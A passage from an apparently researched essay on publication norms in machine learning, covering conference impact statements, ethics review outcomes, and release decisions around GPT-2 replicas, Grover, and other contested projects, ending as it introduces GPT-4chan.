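| Other findings | Median length of 138 words | 11% of 231 sampled statements proposed a mitigation | 44.9% of explanations for "no" in the main track had ten words or fewer |

The percentages in the fourth row measure different things, so the sharp fall and partial recovery may not reflect a change in what authors wrote. In 2020 a paragraph that described only benefits counted as a statement, whereas the EMNLP question was about risks. The search of the 2021 papers would miss a discussion of surveillance that used none of the five phrases. The EMNLP figure is self-reported, and some authors probably exaggerated. The subjects differ too, since NeurIPS publishes a good deal of theory and EMNLP specialises in language.

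Only the drop from 2020 to 2021 provides much evidence about the effect of a rule, because it happened at one conference within a year. Even there, the organisers changed three things at once: the question, the page limit and whether authors could omit the discussion.

### Compliance with reproducibility rules

The same conferences were trying to make research easier to reproduce. The organisers of NeurIPS 2019 said they expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 74.4% of accepted papers came with code in their final version. The figure was below 50% the year before, when NeurIPS merely allowed authors to submit code. Mild encouragement worked much better for code than for impact statements two years later.

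Authors' reports about code also need checking. About 40% of those who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019 said they had provided code when they submitted, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers therefore confirmed code for about 28% of all submissions, though they may have overlooked some.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the reproducibility checklists of 10,405 submissions to four ACL conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors answered "yes" to 62.7% of the items overall, but only 45.9% said they had linked to their code. A similar share, 47%, said at EMNLP 2025 that they had discussed risks. Compliance with reproducibility rules is high mainly for items that take a sentence or two, such as reporting the number of examples in a dataset, whereas releasing code in time for review takes much more work.

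The comparison is fairer at EMNLP 2025, because the same authors answered both kinds of question on one form. They reported their data and experiments much more often than their risks. Jinnath and Zhao found the lowest compliance on questions about human participants, but many papers involve no participants, so those answers are weak evidence of authors' attitudes to ethics.

Authors may comply where reviewers reward them for it. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers gave higher scores to papers with code, and at the ACL conferences, papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. But NeurIPS set no quality standard for impact statements, and Hullman reports that authors cannot see how the statements affect their reviews.

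Careful researchers may both report more details and do better work, so the link between "yes" answers and acceptance doesn't show that reviewers rewarded the answers. Papers with "yes" for every item had lower acceptance rates than this link would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors answered "yes" to everything just to get through the form, and that reviewers judged the papers rather than the answers. Reviewers rated papers that linked to code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but accepted them at almost the same rate as papers without a link.

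The timing also suggests that authors had reasons to share code besides winning reviewers' approval. At NeurIPS 2019, about 40% of authors claimed to have provided code when they first submitted their papers, compared with 74.4% when they submitted the final versions of accepted papers. Accepted papers aren't typical of all submissions, but many authors must have added code after the reviewers had made their decision, when it could no longer influence them. These authors may have hoped that other researchers would use and cite their work, or simply followed the openness norm.

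A good discussion of misuse brings few such rewards, because other researchers cannot build on it as they can on code. In 3,881 responses to a survey at NeurIPS 2019, reviewers also said they wished that a paper without code had included some. A conference that rewarded good risk statements in review might therefore improve them, but it probably could not make readers want them as much as they want code.

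### Whether a compulsory statement makes authors think

There is considerable evidence that authors complied only superficially. Statements became much rarer once NeurIPS stopped requiring them, and at NIME, where nearly every author complied, most wrote little more than the guidelines asked for. ICML supplied authors with boilerplate. ConfReady, a program that Galarnyk and colleagues presented in 2025, can also draft authors' answers to a conference checklist from the text of their paper. Jinnath and Zhao want a minimum word count for explanations, but an author with a language model could reach any minimum in seconds. Their suggestion that reviewers look harder at papers that leave out risks is more promising, because authors would then have to convince another person.

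Still, most theory authors in 2020 wrote a statement although they were allowed not to, and some statements were long and thoughtful. A rule also reaches researchers who would never attend an ethics workshop. Most may write a few dull sentences, but a few may notice a problem while they can still act on it. Ashurst and colleagues add that good guidance and good examples take years to develop. NeurIPS dropped its compulsory statement after one year, so its results don't show what a lasting rule would have achieved. Barnett and colleagues found most statements ineffective but still want audio conferences to require them and to show authors good examples.

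Hullman, a co-author of the audit of NeurIPS 2021, thinks that authors have little incentive to be frank and that machine learning researchers often lack the training to predict social consequences. She suggests that they discuss impacts in the related work section and cite existing criticism of similar technology. They already know how to write that section, and they expect trouble if they leave out an important source. A reader objected that authors would copy the same few citations from paper to paper, however poor the cited work was, and that scholars would rush to publish the critique that everybody cites. There may also be no criticism yet of a really new method.

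The same reader suggested an experiment in which a conference would exempt a random half of its papers from the requirement and look for differences in their effects a year later. This would separate the rule's influence from everything else that changes from year to year, which none of the audits could do. The organisers would have to track what authors did next, such as whether they changed projects or restricted a release, because readers can learn little from a statement about how hard its authors thought.

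## Ethics review: what authors change after peer criticism

Authors usually write an impact statement before anyone has criticised their paper. In an ethics review, other researchers raise specific objections and the authors can answer, so outsiders can compare each objection with what the authors did about it. These reviewers also help decide whether the paper is published, so they have more power than the public critics Crootof had in mind.

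### From an ethics flag to a decision

NeurIPS introduced ethics reviews in 2020, together with the compulsory impact statement. Ordinary reviewers judge a paper's technical quality and can also tick a box to flag an ethical concern. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked them to flag work that reinforced unfair bias or had "a primary purpose of harm or injury", and told them to keep their scores independent of the flag. If the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would review the paper too.

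*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS 2020 sent only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions to ethics review, according to the programme chairs' analysis. All 13 had been flagged and had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove a problematic dataset.

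NeurIPS could already reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) allowed rejection for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Liu and colleagues write that this became possible only in 2021, citing *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), but that post gives the rule for 2021 and doesn't mention the rule for 2020.

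The confusion probably comes from the narrower promise by NeurIPS (2020) not to reject papers solely because of their impact statements. Papers could still be rejected because the research was harmful, but not solely because they described its consequences poorly.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes a process meant to be "educational, not prohibitive". For that reason, the organisers sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if it had no chance of acceptance on technical grounds. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and the organisers aimed to give each flagged paper two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105. Authors learned of the flag when they received their ordinary reviews. The ethics reviews arrived later, during a discussion open to authors, reviewers and area chairs. The most serious cases went to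 the programme chairs.

Ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion in the paper. Sometimes they wanted new experiments, a different dataset, or limits on who could obtain the data or code. They also objected to papers about attacks on publicly deployed systems when the authors had not properly warned the people responsible before publishing. Access limits and advance warnings concern publication itself, whereas many of the reviewers' other concerns, such as the pay and treatment of people who label data, are about how researchers did the work.

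The chairs made acceptance conditional for eight papers, all of which eventually met the conditions. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions.

### How far reviewers agree

In 2021, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. That year, NeurIPS also ran an experiment in which two committees separately assessed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Random flagging would have given an expected overlap of less than one paper, so the flags carried some information. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

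The ethics reviewers also disagreed. According to Bengio and colleagues, among papers that received two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35%, and they split on another 26%. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others had missed papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. The organisers found these papers late in the process by searching for the datasets' names.

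In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report similar trouble the following year. Of the 419 papers flagged in the main track, 115 had no category of concern attached. The ethics chairs checked these by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. Participants were also still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper, even though the call for papers had established two years earlier that they could.

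Such disagreements can help to define a norm. After the 2021 organisers found papers using withdrawn datasets, the 2022 guidelines listed the withdrawn datasets, and a draft code of ethics followed. This fits Crootof's prediction that criticism would define and refine publication norms, although here a conference turned the criticism into rules. Where a community has not yet settled on a norm, reviewers may be able to do little more than record their unease. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 paper on internet censorship, for which researchers had used thousands of people's browsers to test access to websites without those people's knowledge. After long debate, the committee of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy.

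### What authors agreed to change

Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021. The sample included every accepted paper with an ethics review, but only those rejected papers whose authors had made their reviews public. Another 215 rejected papers had ethics reviews that stayed private.

The reviewers recommended adding material in 64 of the 96 reviews (67%) and removing it in 6 (6%). In 49 reviews they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they asked for steps to reduce harm, though sometimes these steps were just more discussion. One reviewer wanted the authors to remove an example of an attack. Ethics reviewers were thus mostly enforcing a norm of disclosure, and very rarely one of withholding.

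Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. One group agreed to replace a withdrawn image dataset, explaining that they had used it only because an earlier conference paper had. Bicchieri describes this kind of conditional behaviour. Other authors defended their work but promised to expand its discussion of harms.

This willingness is probably not typical. Authors replied to 58% of the reviews in this sample of mostly accepted papers, but to only 31% of all 452 ethics reviews that year. Joint replies may have been counted differently in the two figures, but a gap of this size suggests that authors whose papers were rejected replied less often. Authors had seen their technical scores by the time the ethics reviews arrived, and those with low scores had little to gain from a long answer. The conference checked whether authors had followed the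 recommendations only when it had made acceptance conditional on them, so most of the promises depended on the authors' good faith.

### Flagged papers after rejection

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what authors did after peer review. It focuses on ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

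They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag, all from 2022 or later because the 2021 data contained no public flags. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors before resubmitting, so the team searched a large index of scholarly work for combinations of titles, surnames and distinctive terms instead of matching titles alone. This produced 6,618 candidates. They narrowed these to the 601 best matches, read every pair, and kept 446 that they judged to be the same project.

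For each pair of versions, the researchers found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts. If the authors had changed only their claims, limitations or discussion of harms, the researchers classified the change as mainly rhetorical. Changes to methods included new data, models, evaluations or experimental designs. Changes to procedures included consent, oversight, access to data and the terms of release.

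| What changed in relation to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 370 cases (83%), the authors did not change the research itself. In the other 76 (17%), they took steps such as removing identifying details from data, obtaining consent or ethics board approval, testing a system's safety, or restricting access.

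The main division depends on judgement, because a new paragraph about data handling might describe a new procedure or an old one that the authors had failed to mention. The four researchers who did the coding met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed. The 17% could therefore be a few points too high or too low without changing the general result. The finding that almost half the authors made no visible response is more reliable, because it is easier to see that a passage has not changed than to decide how to classify a change.

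### Concessions and the loss of leverage

Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 cases, because comparing two versions of a paper can't explain why authors changed one thing and left another. They found that authors often answered ethical criticism at length in the rebuttal (the written reply to reviewers) and partly conceded the point. Some of these concessions were missing from the later version.

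Their explanation is that authors have good reason to be agreeable during the discussion because reviewers can still raise a paper's scores. After a rejection, those reviewers have no further say, and the next conference will appoint others who may never notice the problem. If conferences resemble the two committees in the NeurIPS experiment, an author who ignores a flag has roughly an 87% chance that the next panel won't flag the paper. The agents in Axelrod's simulation likewise defected when they were unlikely to be seen.

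Authors who keep a promise only while someone can penalise them for breaking it have obeyed the norm without internalising it. This is a serious problem for Crootof's argument, because informed colleagues criticised a particular piece of work in writing, and much of their criticism still led to no visible change.

However, the evidence that authors broke promises to reviewers is weaker than the evidence that papers went unchanged. It comes from 25 cases that the team chose for variety, and the team does not say how many involved a broken promise. In most of the 25, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others, so the ethical concern is very unlikely to be why it wasn't accepted. An author revising such a paper would naturally begin with the technical complaints.

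An author may also think a reviewer's point is wrong but concede it because arguing looks risky. Several rebuttals treated the concern as a dispute about a discipline's conventions or about how much background a paper should give. If the author later drops such a concession, this shows that she never accepted the reviewer's judgement, though she may still assess risks sincerely and reach a different conclusion.

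Following accepted papers would help to separate these explanations. ICLR presumably accepted most of the 641 flagged submissions that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, and reviewers also lose influence over accepted papers once the decision is final. If those authors kept their promises in the published versions, rejection would seem to matter more than the loss of supervision.

The interviews provide some illustration but little evidence, since only three of the 25 invited researchers replied. One described the resubmitted work as "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics, and thought peer review existed "mostly to filter out papers". This researcher had stopped taking reviewers seriously after they repeated objections to text that the authors had already revised. Another rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review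 to a coin flip.

The remaining interviewee called review "an editorial process" and said the central criticism had been about presentation. But this team had cut the part reviewers disliked and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. People's descriptions of their own motives can make a revision sound smaller than it was. Three volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and researchers annoyed by their reviews may have been more inclined to talk.

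### What the 17% leaves out

Nishi and colleagues could study only projects that reappeared in public. They found a later version of 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, which leaves 1,411 unaccounted for. Most of these probably failed for technical reasons, are still under review somewhere, or escaped the search. But an author who fully accepted an ethical criticism might abandon the project, which would then be missing from the data. If 10% of the missing papers were abandoned because of an ethics flag, counting them would raise the share of substantive responses from 17% to about 37%. Nobody knows the real figure. A norm of withholding would sometimes require authors to abandon a project, and this method can't detect when they do.

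Reviewers can also be wrong, and the study counted every box they ticked, whether or not an ethics specialist later agreed. If ICLR's flags were like those at NeurIPS in 2021, where both specialists saw no issue in about 35% of cases, then about 158 of the 446 authors had nothing to fix. The 76 who changed their research would be about 26% of the rest, assuming that all 76 had received a valid flag. That is still a minority, but many of the authors who changed nothing may have been right not to.

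Reviewers flag papers for much more than misuse. Of the 395 main-track papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2023, 76 (19%) had a flag for inappropriate applications and impact (NeurIPS, 2023), the category closest to the concerns behind GPT-2. Reviewers also raised 122 flags for discrimination, bias or fairness and 63 for research integrity, which includes plagiarism, and a paper could have several flags. ICLR's flags are similarly mixed, and the published totals for resubmissions do not separate them by type. Authors may respond differently when told that criminals could use their work than when told to document a dataset.

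The study also has no comparison group of rejected papers without flags. Authors often add evaluations and collect more data for technical reasons, so some of the 76 changes might have happened anyway. Authors may also ignore most technical criticism after a rejection, in which case the low figure reflects how researchers treat reviewers in general more than their attitude to ethics.

Nishi and colleagues asked whether review redirects research, but publication norms often require less. Hecht and colleagues, and later the Partnership on AI, mainly wanted authors to disclose what could go wrong. By that standard, an author who adds an honest discussion of harm after a flag complies with the norm, though Nishi and colleagues class the change as rhetorical. Adding the 153 rhetorical changes to the 76 others gives 229 papers (51%) with some response. The rate of compliance with a disclosure norm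 must be lower, since some of those authors only softened a claim.

The changes relevant to a norm about release are among the 71 papers with new procedures. Restricting access to a dataset, for example, may not change the science, but it can be the kind of change the norm is meant to produce. The team does not report how many of the 71 papers changed their release plans, so compliance with this norm could be anywhere up to 16%.

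Internalisation might also appear in later work. A researcher may leave a finished paper alone because the experiments are over, then plan the next project with the criticism in mind. Many of Do and colleagues' interviewees said past experience had influenced their later decisions. Researchers who had already internalised the norm would also receive fewer flags, so a sample of flagged papers would underrepresent them. Following researchers across projects would test this better than following papers, but would take years.

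### Carrying flags over and reviewing earlier

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that authors should confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about any earlier ethics flag. Authors would give the flag's category and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then reexamine the concern, while the ordinary reviewers and the area chair would not see the earlier review, scores or venue.

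NeurIPS had tried something similar in 2020. Authors had to declare whether a peer-reviewed venue had rejected the paper in the previous 12 months, and summarise the reasons and their changes. Area chairs saw the declaration after the first round of rejections and could pass it on to reviewers. Knowing about a rejection could bias reviewers against a paper whatever its merits. AIhub's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer Review Process* (2020) describes a test of this with 134 junior reviewers and 19 papers. *Peer reviewing in ML*, a researcher's notes on a talk, records that reviewers who knew of an earlier rejection gave significantly lower scores. Hiding the declaration from ordinary reviewers should avoid most of this bias.

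It would be harder to ensure that authors were honest. Other conferences do not publish the reviews of most rejected papers, so an author could omit a flag with little risk unless conferences shared their records. Authors would also have to answer mistaken flags at every venue. A reviewer who knew that a flag would last might hesitate to raise a tentative concern, or might use a flag against a rival. Carrying over only flags that a specialist had confirmed would reduce these drawbacks. The association behind the main language-processing conferences already does some of this screening. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, anyone who flags a paper must justify the flag, and ethics chairs first assess it before ordering a full review.

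Nishi and colleagues also suggest requiring authors to complete an early ethics submission before they can submit the full paper. A reviewer who objects to how data is collected can help much more before collection than after. University ethics boards review research on human subjects before it begins, and Prunkl and colleagues note that most surveys find researchers consider these boards useful, despite complaints about bureaucracy and inconsistent decisions.

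Early review would require many more reviewers. In 2021 each ethics reviewer at NeurIPS handled four or five papers. At that rate, giving two early reviews to every project that became a submission that year would have taken about 4,000 ethics reviewers instead of 105, and projects that never produced a paper would have added to that number. A conference could limit early review to certain subjects, but someone would have to decide which. Researchers would also have to reveal their plans before they had results, and those who fear being scooped would dislike that as much as the biologists Esvelt describes.

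Early review doesn't guarantee careful thought either. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their projects when they applied for grants. Most applicants wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety and didn't discuss future effects on society. They later said they had lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who did consider wider effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

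Employers and universities are better placed than conferences to review work early, and they keep their influence over a researcher after a paper is rejected. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as a reason. This is the organisers' own account of their influence, and they give no results from those reviews. But it suggests that conference review may have spread the norm more effectively by giving institutions a process to copy than by changing the papers it criticised.

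## Individual researchers who released, withheld or withdrew their work

Conference reviewers can delay a paper, but nobody can delay the release of a model that a student trains and posts online. Such cases therefore give a better idea of how argument, example and criticism can influence what researchers release when there is no rule.

In 2019 OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, but anyone with enough computing power could try to rebuild it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried and decided to keep his version private, while Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published theirs.

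### Why Leahy kept his model private

Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimates that he spent 200 hours and €600–800 on the project, mostly in April and May. Google supplied the computing, which was the expensive part, for free through a programme for researchers and did not require a formal application from him.

On 6 June, Leahy (2019) announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In a companion essay of about 11,000 words, he argued, among other things, that releasing it might help people deal with misinformation online, and he asked readers to show him where he was wrong. On 13 June he wrote that he would not release it.

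*The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a discussion on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with his own post, quotes much of his explanation. Many of the people who had written to him, perhaps most, supported the release. Three OpenAI staff members talked with him for about an hour. He learned that OpenAI had debated its decision more than its announcement suggested, and heard more about the possible dangers. He found the staff members respectful and helpful, but they did not persuade him.

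Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. Leahy took from their conversation that GPT-2 itself mattered little, but that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and researchers needed to have accepted safety norms before then. He also took from it that if people expected only to be penalized for delaying a release, laboratories would compete by taking fewer precautions.

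Bostrom and colleagues recommend going along with others in action while keeping one's own opinion. Leahy did roughly this, since he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. He had also given everyone 25 days to object before he acted, which most people who could break a norm alone don't do.

Crootof counts Leahy's decision as a sign that OpenAI's example was spreading. The decision is good evidence of that, but weak evidence for her claim about criticism, because Leahy credited people who had reasoned with him politely. The only ridicule he discussed was what researchers might face for delaying a release, and he wanted the field to stop it.

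Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about Leahy's motives. One suspected that he took the arguments seriously because friendly, high-status people made them, and guessed that he would have released the model out of spite if the same arguments had come as insults. Another replied that an hour with OpenAI had not changed his mind, and that he had given substantive answers to plenty of snide comments. A third thought he should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing what amounted to a public ultimatum. But Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy without the public post, so a private approach might have ended in a release.

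The decision also cost Leahy less than it seemed to. OpenAI helped him test the model, and it turned out to be much worse than the original. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) gives the results of three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, on which lower scores are better:

| Test | OpenAI's full model | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

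Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. He thought someone might still use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his message in any case. He believed he had found the faults in his training setup and could easily fix them, but he decided not to try for the time being. Leaving the model unfixed was probably a larger sacrifice than withholding it, since a working copy would have made him well known.

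He withheld only the weights of his largest model. He had already published his code, his instructions for building the dataset, and a model slightly larger than the biggest that OpenAI had released by then.

Leahy's later actions are better evidence about internalisation than the decision itself. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to reproduce GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, and to publish the results. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that researchers with little money need access to large models to study their dangers, and that models the size of GPT-3 were safe enough to share because GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe. Leahy later wrote that EleutherAI had never released anything that advanced the state of the art, and that it had delayed or withheld some discoveries because they seemed hazardous.

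Leahy seems to have kept assessing risks after public attention had passed, and he usually decided to publish. Whether he followed the norm depends on how it is defined. By his own account he had internalised a norm of assessing risks in good faith, but he kept to the stricter norm of withholding what a leading laboratory withholds for about a year.

### Why Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs

The Brown students published their replica of GPT-2 in August 2019, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version and more than two months before it released the full one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues give two reasons for publishing it in *OpenGPT-2* (2019).

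Withholding GPT-2 could protect people only if the model was hard to copy, and two students had shown that it was not. Neither had worked on language models before. They valued the computing they used at about $50,000, and slower methods would have cost less. Many other people could therefore copy the model too, including people with worse intentions.

They also argued that defenders needed the model. The team that built Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, had found that a strong generator of fake text was also the best detector of it. Analytics India Magazine, in *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, quotes Cohen as saying the release would let everyone discuss security and help researchers prepare for future abuse.

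These are serious arguments, and nothing suggests that the students skipped the assessment Crootof asks for. OpenAI itself cited detecting machine-written text as a reason for publishing the full model in November. But the two reasons are in tension. If a pair of beginners can rebuild the model, so can most of the people who want to build detectors. Release then helps defenders mainly by saving them $50,000, and it saves attackers the same amount. Spammers and pranksters are less likely than universities to have the money or patience to rebuild the model, so an easy download may help them more. The students could also have shared the weights only with researchers, as the Grover team was already doing.

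The students' point about cost proved right in the long run. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch by then cost around $20, compared with the students' estimate of about $50,000. No norm could have kept such a model scarce for long, and restraint could have delayed its spread by months at most.

Their decision seems to have caused little harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly in the weeks after the first announcement, which OpenAI attributed to press coverage. OpenAI also noticed that these people understood little about machine learning. By November it had seen no one write code for spam or phishing with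 the model. Governments and organised criminals are much harder to monitor, so these findings are reassuring mainly about amateurs.

Leahy and the Brown students had the same kind of model and had thought about the same risks. One difference is that OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately, by his account, while Gokaslan and his colleagues at Brown tried several times to reach the researchers who had built GPT-2 and failed. They were asking about technical details, not whether to publish, and a conversation might have changed nothing. Still, OpenAI missed a chance to defend its policy to the people who were about to undo it.

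The Brown students also had more to gain from releasing their model than Leahy did. Their replica performed about as well as the original on most tests, while Leahy had found out that his model was poor.

Partial releases by others had also made the students' work easier. The Grover team had withheld the weights of its largest model but published its code, which the students adapted, keeping most of its settings. They also used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. Each laboratory had withheld what seemed dangerous in its own system, but Grover's code helped the students rebuild the model that OpenAI had held back.

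Google supplied the computing for both replicas, which the students note was not an endorsement of their views. A company that gives away tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing could ask applicants what they intend to publish, and would have more influence over them than any critic.

### The teams that limited their own releases

Crootof also lists three organisations that followed OpenAI's lead in the spring and summer of 2019.

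The best documented case is that of the Grover team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Rowan Zellers explains the team's choices in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). The team published its code and the weights of its smaller models, and gave the weights of the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for them. Zellers writes that OpenAI's staged release partly inspired this arrangement.

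He spends most of the essay, however, arguing for openness. Grover could not yet write news of human quality, and anyone using it for propaganda would need a lot of human labour to keep the articles on message. The largest model cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could afford a bigger one. Grover could also distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92–97% accuracy, and researchers needed the weights to build on this detection ability. Zellers complains that OpenAI showed its best model to journalists but gave researchers working on defences only a weaker version.

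He was also dissatisfied with his own team's procedure. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and the team had written the rules alone, so the next group with a larger model might write different ones. He wanted the whole community to set the rules, and suggested that reviewers might study a small version of a risky model and vote on whether to release the large one. Nobody in 2019 had the authority to hold such a vote, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues propose.

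Despite the restriction, a visitor to Grover's public website could generate a few convincing fake articles without the weights. Jonathan Fly, who spent a night experimenting with the site, reports in *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* (2019) that it let anyone generate text with the full-size model. The team switched the website to a smaller model and then restored the large one. A website is still safer than a download, because its owners can limit how much each visitor generates and can switch it off.

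Hugging Face, which makes language-processing software, released a chatbot in May 2019 with an explanation of how people could misuse such systems and how to recognise a misleading one. It withheld a larger model. AI21 Labs, a start-up, limited its text generator to 345 million parameters because the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover were that size.

AI21's reasoning is easy to follow and check, which helps a norm spread. But a company that promises to publish nothing larger than what is already public can publish a larger model as soon as any other group does, so the group that releases the most sets the limit. That limit rose in August, when OpenAI released its next version and the Brown students published theirs.

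In September, Salesforce released the whole of CTRL, a language model slightly larger than the full GPT-2, along with an analysis of its social effects. Solaiman and colleagues count this among the cautious approaches, and report that Salesforce was trying out a process based on Partnership on AI's early work on publication norms. Salesforce therefore complied with a norm of assessing and disclosing risks, but not with one of withholding models of that size.

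How much of this was imitation is uncertain. Zellers acknowledges OpenAI's influence, and OpenAI describes both Grover and Hugging Face as having explicitly adopted similar approaches, though OpenAI had an interest in having followers. A start-up also has commercial reasons to keep its best model private. The people involved were in close touch, and OpenAI thanked Zellers, the head of Hugging Face, Leahy, both Brown students and Crootof for comments on drafts of its report. Examples and arguments spread quickly in so small a group, but the wider field may have ignored them.

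Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes these releases as trials of new ways to share work in a field where open sharing is routine. "Trial" seems a better word than "norm" for what happened in 2019, since most restrictions lasted only a few months.

### A dispute over faces generated from voices

Public condemnation usually starts after a work has appeared. Speech2Face, which generates a picture of a speaker's face from a voice recording, drew little protest when it was shown at a computer vision conference in June 2019. A similar project did draw protest at NeurIPS that December. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Google who studied AI ethics, called it transphobic on Twitter and said this line of research should not exist.

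Hanna objected that the paper treated gender as a physical property of a person, that the system would probably work less well on the voices of transgender people, that its mistakes could then misrepresent them, and that the police or others could use it for surveillance. If the police circulated a generated picture of a wanted transgender person, for instance, it might show someone of the wrong gender.

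Some researchers agreed. Others saw nothing wrong with the paper, thought such software could help identify criminals, or asked whether anyone should stop a line of scientific inquiry. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the field's main American association, argued that if leading conferences accepted this kind of study, researchers would have less credibility when they objected to companies that claimed to judge job applicants by their faces.

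The critics had no power over the paper, which NeurIPS had already accepted, and it stayed in the proceedings. NeurIPS introduced ethics review the following year, but Iason Gabriel, the DeepMind philosopher who led the new process, did not think any single paper had been a tipping point. The organisers had expected that, without a procedure, something troubling would get through sooner or later. The dispute may have been one of many things that strengthened that expectation.

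Hanna's objections concern accuracy, classification and surveillance, and each calls for a different remedy. Better data might reduce the system's errors but would also make it more useful for surveillance. Authors who wanted to comply could not have satisfied all of these objections by rewriting a paragraph, and Hanna did not think they should try.

### A paper on predicting criminality

In May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that a team there had developed software to predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were likely to be a criminal. The university claimed that the software was 80% accurate and had no racial bias, and said that Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, would publish the research. The university took the announcement down after an online outcry.

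In June the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter against the paper, and more than 2,000 people eventually signed it. The signatories argued that no such system could be free of racial bias. Software of this kind learns from records of arrests and convictions, which reflect whom the police stop and whom the courts punish. Even software that predicted those records perfectly would reproduce their bias. The signatories wanted Springer Nature to drop the paper and explain publicly why such work was unsound, and they wanted all publishers to refuse similar studies.

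Springer Nature replied that it had never accepted the paper. The researchers had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings Springer was to publish, and after peer review the series editor had decided to reject it on 16 June, about a week before the letter came out. If this account is correct, the letter did not cause the rejection. The outcry in May might have influenced the decision, or the reviewers might have found the paper bad.

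This comes closer to Crootof's laugh test than anything else in these cases, because the critics attacked the reasoning as well as the likely uses. They also turned a complaint about one paper into a general rule that other researchers could apply or dispute. The rule is broad, however. A publisher that refused every study using criminal justice records to predict criminality could also reject studies meant to show how badly such predictions work.

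### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher who makes popular YouTube videos, released a model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned an open model from EleutherAI on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism and abuse. He then had the model post on the board tens of thousands of times without telling users that the posts were machine-generated, and put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

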